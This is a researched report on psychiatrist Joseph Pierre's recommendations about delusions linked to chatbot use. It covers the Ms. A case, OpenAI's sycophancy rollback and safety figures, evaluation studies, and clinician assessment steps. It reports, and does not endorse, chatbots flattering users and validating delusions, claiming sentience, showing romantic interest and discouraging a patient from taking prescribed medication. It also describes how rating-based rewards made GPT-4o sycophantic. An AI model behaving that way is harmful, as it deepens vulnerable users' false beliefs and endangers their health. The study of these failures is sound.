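# Joseph M. Pierre's recommendations to AI companies, clinicians and users on chatbot delusions

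## The cases and reasoning behind Pierre's advice

Joseph M. Pierre is a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where he heads an adult inpatient unit at Langley Porter Psychiatric Hospital. Since 2025 he has advised AI companies, clinicians and users, in articles and interviews, on delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. His UCSF profile, *Joseph Pierre, MD*, describes research on the "grey area" between mental illness and normality, especially conspiracy theories and other beliefs that resemble delusions. He also wrote *False* (2025), a book on why people believe things that aren't true, and writes the *Psychology Today* blog Psych Unseen. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next.

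Psychosis means, roughly, a loss of touch with reality. A person in psychosis may have hallucinations, seeing or hearing things that are not there, or delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. In an August 2025 PBS News interview with Yang and Young, *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, Pierre said that the chatbot cases had mostly involved delusions.

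The press calls such cases "AI psychosis", a term that isn't in any diagnostic manual. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which covers psychotic symptoms that appear alongside chatbot use, whatever the cause. He uses "AI-exacerbated psychosis" when chatbot use makes an existing illness or vulnerability worse, and "AI-induced psychosis" when it brings on psychosis in someone with no significant psychiatric history. He told PBS that he saw evidence for both, and that the first was probably much more common.

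Pierre's evidence from practice was limited to the handful of patients he had seen by then, all ill enough to need hospitalization. Some had obvious, long-standing mental illness that worsened while they were using AI, and a few had no substantial mental health problems before. He thought cases without earlier problems were fairly rare, given how many people use chatbots and how few reports had surfaced. A later study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center also found AI-related psychosis rare overall, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

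### The case of Ms. A

Pierre and three UCSF colleagues described one of these cases in detail in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta et al., 2025). It concerned a 26-year-old medical professional whom they call Ms. A. They knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, a different kind of case in which a person became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a toxic salt, at a chatbot's suggestion.

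Ms. A had been diagnosed with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never had psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked extensively with large language models in her studies and job and understood well how they work, but she had never used a chatbot.

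She began using OpenAI's GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know whether he had left an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find" so that they could talk again. Through another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more and more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

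ChatGPT warned her that it could not take her brother's place, and it ruled out a "full consciousness download". But it also listed many "digital footprints" that he had left online. It described "digital resurrection tools" as "emerging in real life" and suggested that she could use them to make an AI that imitated him and held "real-feeling" conversations with her. ChatGPT became more encouraging as her conviction grew. "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something," it wrote, and added that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm".

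Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, speaking fast and jumping from one idea to the next. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors tried three antipsychotics in turn, stopped the stimulant and tapered the antidepressant. She recovered fully from the delusions on a low dose of the third antipsychotic, cariprazine, with clonazepam as needed for sleep, and went home after seven days. Her discharge diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

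Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the venlafaxine and methylphenidate. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, which had automatically moved her to a newer model, GPT-5. She named it Alfred, after Batman's butler, told it to give her a form of psychotherapy, and talked with it at length about whether a man she was getting to know liked her. Three months after the first episode, air travel left her short of sleep again and she relapsed. She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. In hospital, she restarted cariprazine and recovered within three days. She told her doctors that she had long been prone to "magical thinking" and that in future she would use ChatGPT only for work.

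She also told them that GPT-5 had been "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o. The word "manipulate" suggests that she had felt herself steering the older model toward the answers she wanted. Her remark is one patient's impression, and her medication and state of mind had also changed between the two episodes, so it does not establish a difference between the models.

### Immersion, deification and sycophancy

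Pierre's explanation begins with a user who is already vulnerable in some way. Pierre and colleagues count many things as vulnerabilities, including undiagnosed psychotic or mood disorders, a family history of psychosis, lost sleep, recent stress or trauma, and use of drugs including caffeine, cannabis and prescription stimulants. They also include belief in the paranormal, a tendency to see depth in vacuous statements, or simply a willingness to suspend disbelief and play along with a fantasy.

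People have long tended to treat a computer that answers in text as though it were human, which researchers call the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. Companies also design chatbots to be engaging, which makes them sycophantic. They tend to flatter users and validate what they say, even when it is wrong. Pierre calls this "confirmation bias on steroids", a phrase from his own book. A person who searches the web for support for a strange idea will usually find some disagreement, but a sycophantic chatbot may offer none, and it elaborates on the idea in fluent prose. Pierre and colleagues argue that when the conversation turns to metaphysical questions, this constant agreement can impair reality testing, the ability to tell what is real from what is imagined.

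Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist who was not involved in Ms. A's case, said in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* article about her that a chatbot has "no epistemic independence" from its user, meaning that it has no grasp of reality of its own with which to resist the user's ideas. Talking to a chatbot is in effect talking to oneself, often in an amplified form.

The Wall Street Journal reported a case that ended far worse than Ms. A's. A 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT repeatedly validated his bizarre, paranoid delusions ("I believe you"). MedPage Today recounted the case in an article reposted as Awesome Capital's *You're Not Crazy* (2025). The man was not Pierre's patient, and a news story cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed, but the term "sycophancy" is meant to describe this kind of exchange.

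Pierre also describes two patterns in how people use chatbots, which he says he has seen fairly consistently across cases. He calls one immersion, in which people use chatbots for hours upon hours and neglect human company, sleep and sometimes food. Sycophancy encourages immersion because people can come to prefer a companion that always agrees to friends and relatives who might object. Immersion then cuts them off from the people most likely to challenge a false belief. Pierre and colleagues cite a survey in which up to a third of teenagers found chatbot conversations more satisfying than human ones, and another in which nearly half of the chatbot users who reported a mental health condition had used language models for psychological support. Both figures make it plausible that some people replace human company with a chatbot, though neither survey was about psychosis.

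Pierre uses "deification" to mean treating a chatbot as a superhuman or even godlike intelligence that can be relied on for the truth. He objects that companies do not build chatbots to be accurate. A language model generates plausible text that mirrors the user's content and style, and plausible text is often wrong. In experiments that Pierre and colleagues cite, users overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their trust depended much more on how intelligent the model seemed than on how human it seemed. Other research they cite linked keenness to use AI with knowing less about it and seeing it as magical. None of these studies looked at people who became psychotic. Pierre infers the link between misplaced trust and delusion from a small number of patients, and he and his co-authors say only that such trust "might be" a risk factor.

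Ms. A's long nights with the chatbot are a clear instance of immersion, and the logs show its sycophancy. Deification is harder to find. She acted as though ChatGPT held hidden knowledge that the right prompt would unlock, but she also understood how language models work. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla (2026) uses her understanding to argue against the idea that education protects people.

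Pierre also wrote about sycophancy for a general medical readership in a BMJ opinion piece, *Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?*, published on 23 October 2025. According to López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Pierre warned in the piece that chatbots may encourage delusions by validating what users feel. He noted that people have compared chatbots to a Ouija board or a "psychic's con" more than to a source of truth because they also make so many errors.

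His recommendations follow this explanation fairly closely. Sycophancy is a property of the product, so fixing it is up to the companies that train the chatbots. Pierre and colleagues call for safer products and government regulation, and Pierre has also raised the idea, on PBS, of warning labels. Immersion and deification are user behaviors, and the proposed remedies are restored sleep, "digital detoxes" and AI literacy, which means knowing how chatbots produce their answers and why those answers can be wrong. Vulnerability is mostly a matter for clinicians, who can find out about a patient's history, medication and sleep. Pierre and his co-author Karthik Sarma want them to ask about chatbots too.

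OpenAI told PBS that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. If so, a chatbot becomes less safe over a night of continuous use, which makes immersion a problem for the manufacturer as well as the user. Pierre described the responsibility as shared between makers and consumers.

### Does chatbot use cause the psychosis?

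Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist, told López González that heavy chatbot use and psychosis might be linked in three ways. Heavy use may be a symptom of the illness. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Or chatbot use may trigger psychosis in a person who might never otherwise have had it, as lost sleep and some drugs can. Or it may worsen an illness that was coming anyway, making it start sooner or become more severe.

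Pierre has described what he sees as a "dose effect", because the people affected are typically those who use chatbots for hours on end. In pharmacology, harm that rises with the dose is good evidence that the drug is responsible, but the evidence is much weaker here. If oncoming psychosis drives people to chatbots, the sickest people will also be the heaviest users, just as they would be if chatbots were making them sick. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a 2026 paper on possible mechanisms, describes it as equally plausible that both happen, with a vulnerable person drawn to intensive chatbot use that then compounds the illness.

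Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that several factors in Ms. A's history may have contributed to her psychosis or may make its cause harder to determine: a mood disorder, a prescription stimulant, lost sleep and a self-described tendency toward magical thinking. They think her illness was either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fueled by lack of sleep and heightened activity. They also suspect that many people the press has described as previously healthy had similar risk factors that no one had looked for carefully.

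Pierre and his co-authors report that when she relapsed, her delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the possibility that its role is "more coincidental than causal". They add that delusions have always borrowed from the technology of their time, and that recent press coverage could reflect a moral panic. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist, similarly told Live Science that patients once had delusions about radio and television, and later about the internet, so AI may be a new medium for psychosis more than a new mechanism.

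The relapse is weak evidence either way, though. Ms. A had stopped her antipsychotic, gone back on a stimulant and lost sleep again. She had also resumed venlafaxine, an antidepressant. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and her doctors had not yet ruled out that diagnosis. She might well have relapsed without any chatbot. She had also held the belief about her brother before, so it did not have to form afresh. A chatbot could therefore have helped create the delusion in the first episode even if it was unnecessary for the second.

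The strongest evidence that ChatGPT had a causal role comes from the chat logs of Ms. A's first episode, which let her doctors follow the belief as it formed instead of relying on her memory. Pierre and colleagues argue that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role", whereas a television is a passive object in the delusion of a patient who thinks it is sending her messages. Pierre told Live Science that "there was no precursor" and that Ms. A had not believed she could reach her brother before the night of immersive use.

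That is good evidence about timing, but it is less useful for separating the chatbot's effect from that of sleep loss, because Ms. A also went without sleep on the night of immersive use, on top of the 36-hour deficit. The logs show that she raised the idea of a hidden AI brother herself and that ChatGPT then embellished it, so "facilitation" seems a fair description. The logs can't show whether she would have become psychotic anyway, perhaps with some other delusion. Paul Appelbaum, another Columbia psychiatrist, told Live Science that in a single case it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot set off an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

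In August 2026, Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard described a case with fewer confounders in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*. Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. The patient, a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and other deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them.

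He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but the staff treated him with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, against his will. His symptoms faded gradually after discharge. Seven months later he had none and was working full time. His doctors found no drug use or physical illness, and they conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

Sarma, by contrast, considers it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure" (*Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, UCSF Magazine, Fall 2026). Sarma has disclosed a relationship with OpenAI, according to a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital, but the doubt is reasonable, and the case of Østergaard's patient does not resolve it. The first episode of bipolar disorder often comes in the twenties. If a man with no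 psychiatric history becomes manic while writing a thesis, the chatbot may have harmed him, or he may have been about to fall ill anyway.

In an earlier article, *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard proposed that reinforcing false beliefs is probably not the main way chatbots could bring on mania. He suggested that they could also boost an already elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts and talk, fuel hypersexuality, and deprive the user of sleep. The abstract of the 2026 report does not mention how much the man slept, which leaves open whether lost sleep contributed. If Østergaard is right, his proposal is also relevant to Ms. A, whose racing speech and ideas look much like mania. In such cases, immersion and the sleep loss it causes would matter more than Pierre's model suggests, and sycophancy toward false beliefs would matter somewhat less.

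The disagreement is partly about what counts as a vulnerability. Munkholm and Østergaard report a man without a personal or family history of mental illness, which is close to what Pierre means by AI-induced psychosis. Sarma's standard, the absence of any risk factor or underlying vulnerability, is much harder to meet. The list that Pierre and colleagues drew up includes caffeine, recent stress and willingness to play along with a fantasy, so hardly anyone would qualify, and a student working on a thesis almost certainly would not. Researchers can also always propose a hidden predisposition after the fact. To test for one, they would have to record people's risk factors and chatbot use before anyone fell ill and then follow them. Dadlani said the question needs this kind of longer-term data.

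## What AI companies should do, and what OpenAI has done

Pierre's requests to AI companies are brief and fairly general. In the August 2025 PBS interview with Yang and Young, he said that companies "ought to be thinking about how to make a safer product" and might use warning labels, or warnings about what inappropriate use looks like. In the report on Ms. A, Pierre and colleagues wrote that growing awareness of the problem should help bring about government regulation and safer products, but they did not specify what the regulation should require. Pierre told PBS that sycophancy is what puts some people at risk, so a safer product would be less sycophantic.

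Pierre did not ask companies in either place to build in a limit on session length, although immersion is one of his two main risk factors. He gives his advice about hours of use to users instead.

OpenAI's response is the easiest to follow because the company has published a series of posts about the problem. Several of its measures came before Pierre's interview, and none of the posts mentions him, so there is no reason to credit him with the measures.

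### A less sycophantic chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company thinks this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

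The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. It decided to go with the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and promised to add sycophancy tests. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's own account directly supports Pierre's claim that sycophancy comes from the way companies build chatbots.

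The withdrawal only returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5 replaced it as the default that month. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often.

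The same post describes a remaining weakness. If someone who had not slept for two nights enthusiastically told ChatGPT that they were invincible and could drive around the clock, it might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. Ms. A's first night with the chatbot went much like that. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep loss and recommend rest instead.

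Pierre told PBS that OpenAI had tried to make a safer version and met a backlash, because users disliked a chatbot that was less agreeable and validating. Users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and pleaded for the old model. Harrison Dupré reported in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* that OpenAI restored it within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to users, "Ok, we hear you all on 4o." Keith Sakata, another UCSF psychiatrist, said that companies faced a "brutal choice" between keeping users happy, even if that meant reinforcing false beliefs, and risking losing them.

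OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying ChatGPT subscribers until 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By January only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Outside developers could keep using the model in their own products after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

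OpenAI's other changes in 2026 concern both safety and tone. It introduced age prediction for under-18s in most markets. It also said that the feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, and the company promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as a response to users' feedback on tone and conversational flow. OpenAI is again adjusting the model toward what users like, which is what went wrong in April 2025. These changes need not bring sycophancy back, since a warm chatbot can still disagree with its user, but OpenAI's January announcement includes no figures on how the warmth settings affect replies to delusions.

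### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI gave its most detailed account of delusions in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. It estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. To get these figures, the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches with a detection system.

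Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, put the weekly figure at 560,000 people, but caution that it comes from automated analysis and isn't peer-reviewed. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The figure also includes people who were already ill when they opened ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed.

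OpenAI reported three improvements from an update to GPT-5:

- In real traffic, replies that fell short of its guides became 65% less common than with the GPT-5 of 15 August.
- Clinicians who graded replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o.
- On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new version met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5.

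OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, so the figures need outside confirmation. The 27% is still informative because it means that the model OpenAI had presented in August as an improvement failed nearly three quarters of these cases, although the company had picked them because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but it listed that result under self-harm and suicide and gave no such figure for delusions. Pierre's concern about hours of continuous use makes the figure most relevant to delusions.

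Good replies to delusions are hard to specify. Agreeing with a delusion may strengthen it, but bluntly telling users they are ill may drive them away, perhaps to another chatbot that agrees with them, before the first can point them toward help. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In OpenAI's example of the kind of reply it was aiming for, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT first acknowledges the fear, then says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It suggests slow breathing and other calming exercises, and recommends talking to a professional, a friend or a crisis line. It also tells the user that the feeling doesn't mean they are "crazy". ChatGPT had given Ms. A almost the same reassurance, but while encouraging her to keep looking for her brother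 instead of denying her belief. The sample reply ends with "Let's keep talking" and another question, which is kind but may be the wrong thing to offer someone who has already been chatting all night.

Sensible advice from a chatbot does not cancel out its validation of a delusion elsewhere in the conversation. Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his 30s, became manic after taking psilocybin and other drugs, which they consider a more likely cause than the chatbot. GPT-4o advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. It also told him "You're not lost in delusion" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

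### Do newer models validate delusions less?

The first large test by outside clinicians came from Columbia University. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages expressing symptoms such as suspiciousness, grandiosity and hallucinations. They paired each with an ordinary message of similar length and structure. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they gave all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version available without an account. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

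All three did much worse on the psychotic messages. The odds of a worse rating were about 43 times higher than for the ordinary messages with the free version, 14 times higher with GPT-4o and 9 times higher with GPT-5. These ratios are so large partly because the ordinary messages nearly always got good replies, and they do not mean that GPT-5 gave nine times as many bad answers. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, from about 4 to 21 for GPT-5 and from 6 to 37 for GPT-4o, so the study is not firm evidence that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o.

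GPT-5 performed better than the free version, which is notable, according to the JAMA Network news release on the study, because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor. In an exploratory analysis, ChatGPT handled grandiose and disorganized messages worse than delusional ones. This is worrying because many of the reported cases look like mania.

The researchers called the rate of poor replies unacceptable in a clinical or public health context, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). They acknowledged that newer versions had since come out. They tested ChatGPT with single messages before the October update, so their results cannot show whether that update worked or what happens in a long conversation.

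In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label each message for 28 kinds of behavior, then checked a sample by hand and found moderate agreement. Sycophancy appeared in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"). In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long.

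These people had come to harm, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, too few to tell whether GPT-5 is safer, though it still showed sycophancy and delusional content. The researchers ask more of companies than Pierre has. They want general-purpose chatbots to stop claiming sentience or showing romantic or platonic interest in users, and they want companies to share anonymized data on harmful incidents with independent researchers.

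In August 2026, much of the same team used these logs to compare models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They took 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations and had each model reply to every user message. Another language model judged the replies. The "delusional" category includes claims of sentience, false claims about the chatbot's abilities and talk of awakening or emergence, as well as endorsing a delusion.

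| Model | Delusional replies | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original chats | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

The original chats are a poor baseline because the team chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did better when it answered again. The fair comparison is with GPT-4o's new replies, and GPT-5.4's contained much less delusional content. Sycophancy also fell, but only to about the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises.

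OpenAI's newer models seem to validate delusions considerably less than GPT-4o did. Ms. A's impression that GPT-5 was harder to manipulate fits this, although the better evidence is about later models than the one she used. Other companies have made uneven progress. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

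GPT-5.4 still produced more delusional content in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation before an excerpt, the rate of delusional content rose by roughly 4 percentage points for every 100 messages. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### Warnings and limits on use

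OpenAI's closest match to the warnings Pierre suggested is a reminder to take a break. Since 4 August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up in long sessions that reads, "is this a good time for a break?" Users can dismiss it by clicking "Keep chatting", as someone who expects to reach a dead brother within the hour probably would. The reminder is meant to limit immersion, but it doesn't explain why a long session might be risky or mention that ChatGPT's answers can be wrong.

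OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly.

There is a reasonable case for firmer limits, though Pierre has not made it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin point out in *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) that a human listener eventually gets tired or irritated and leaves, whereas a chatbot can explore a worrying idea indefinitely. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The DelusionEval results suggest that newer models still have a version of this problem. Nobody knows whether a time limit would prevent any psychosis, and users could get around one by opening a different chatbot.

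Pierre's co-author Karthik Sarma has suggested that companies could restrict a person's access to the chatbot, or alert the parents if the user is a child, when chat logs contain markers of an acute mental health crisis. He told López González that the logs might contain such markers, which he hopes to find in a planned study by UCSF and Stanford. "We need data to establish those decision points," he said.

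Some of OpenAI's measures already work on a similar principle. By October 2025, ChatGPT was moving sensitive conversations to safer models. When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm someone else, it passes the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account.

Restricting access because of a suspected delusion would require more accurate detection than researchers have shown. In the chat-log study, the language model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed only 82. It did better on suicidal thoughts, with 69 of 81 confirmed. A false alarm does little damage if it only leads to a more careful reply, but much more if it locks people out or alerts their parents. Moore and colleagues suggest exploring another option, in which crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation.

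### Regulation

Stokel-Walker reports in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (2025) that several US states, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah, have banned or strictly limited the use of chatbots for therapy. These laws would do little about a case like Ms. A's first episode, because she was not looking for treatment. Laura Vowels, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton, told Stokel-Walker that regulators will never move as fast as the technology, and that companies can avoid rules on mental health products by labeling theirs "wellness".

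In October 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI published its figures on psychosis and mania, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could "safely relax the restrictions" in most cases.

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations including dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, as Moore and colleagues note in their chat-log study. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

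## What clinicians should ask and do

Pierre and Sarma both say that clinicians should ask patients about chatbot use and that patients should raise it themselves. Sarma told López González that some patients fear judgment, but that the safest relationship with a doctor is open and honest. Many others now give the same advice, including Shen and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT with psychotic messages and want clinicians to ask routinely, as Psychiatric News reported. According to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, Keith Sakata and other doctors are adding questions about AI to their new-patient intake.

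A 2026 paper in JAMA Psychiatry extends the advice beyond psychosis, recommending that clinicians routinely ask patients about their use of AI for emotional support and health information (Chatterjee, 2026, *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients*). Co-author Shaddy Saba of New York University recommends asking without judgment, much as a therapist would ask about alcohol or drugs (InsideHook, *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*).

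In Psychology Today's *Why Is AI-Associated Psychosis Happening and Who's at Risk?*, Pierre wrote that the more he asks patients about chatbots, the more he discovers how prevalent the phenomenon is. That is a good reason to keep asking, but it can't establish how common the problem is. The number of cases can only rise as he asks more patients, and calculating a rate also requires the number asked. He also works mainly with people ill enough to be in hospital, who are unlike most chatbot users. Because chatbots are so popular, many people with psychosis will be using one by coincidence.

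John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has had a different experience. He told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. His impression is no better than Pierre's as a measure of prevalence, though it does suggest that a psychiatrist can watch for these cases and still see few of them.

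### Whom to ask first

The best guide so far is the Vanderbilt study by Bergson and colleagues, published in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. Clinicians at the medical center had noticed more patients with delusions related to AI, so they searched its records. Psychiatric News reports that the search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions related to AI, but their records contained no evidence of AI use.

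Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions related to AI. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the AI psychosis cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%. It rarely set off new symptoms. These percentages mean that at least seven of the 28 patients were in a first episode but had symptoms before the chatbot made them worse, so a first episode is not a sign that the chatbot started the illness. The results fit Pierre's view that chatbots worsen psychosis more often than they induce it, although the researchers used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

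The study suggests that clinicians prioritize asking about chatbots when a patient is in a first episode or seems to be approaching one. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, explained that people in the early stages find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will readily supply. It is also sensible to prioritize known patients whose symptoms have recently worsened, because the chatbot often amplified symptoms.

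These priorities rest on only 28 cases, of which 17 (61%) were first episodes. That percentage does not measure a first-episode patient's risk of AI psychosis. Clinicians may also take a fuller history from newly ill patients, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in the notes.

Patient records miss chatbot use when nobody asks about it. Some of the 28 patients with AI-related delusions but no evidence of AI use may have been using a chatbot. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a Danish study with the same problem. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found mentions in the records of only 126. They judged that 38 of these patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. Østergaard called the result "the tip of the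 iceberg", since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search could find only patients who had happened to mention them.

Changes in how often staff ask about chatbot use can also distort trends. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. But chatbot use was growing over the same period, and clinicians were becoming more aware of the problem.

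### An order of assessment

Pierre and Sarma advise clinicians to ask about chatbot use. The more detailed assessment below draws on the risk factors that Pierre and colleagues list in their report on Ms. A, and on other clinicians' work. One source is *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, September 2026), a guide to interviewing patients. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Its developers based it on the literature and their own clinical judgment, and describe it as provisional and unvalidated.

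| Step | What to find out | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount and timing | Hours per day, use at night, and whether use rose before or after symptoms began | Stated advice to ask about use; details from Pierre's "immersion" and AWARE |
| 2. Sleep | Whether the chatbot is costing the patient sleep, or the sleep loss came first | Pierre's risk factors; AWARE |
| 3. Beliefs about the chatbot | Whether the patient thinks it is conscious, superhuman or always right | Pierre's "deification"; UCSF questionnaire |
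| 4. Human company | Whether the patient has withdrawn from friends and family | Pierre's "immersion"; AWARE |
| 5. Stimulants and other drugs | Prescribed stimulants, caffeine, cannabis and other drugs | Pierre's risk factors |
| 6. Psychiatric history | Past psychosis or mood episodes, family history, magical thinking | Pierre's risk factors |
| 7. Chat logs | What the patient and chatbot wrote, if the patient agrees to share it | Pierre's team did this for Ms. A |

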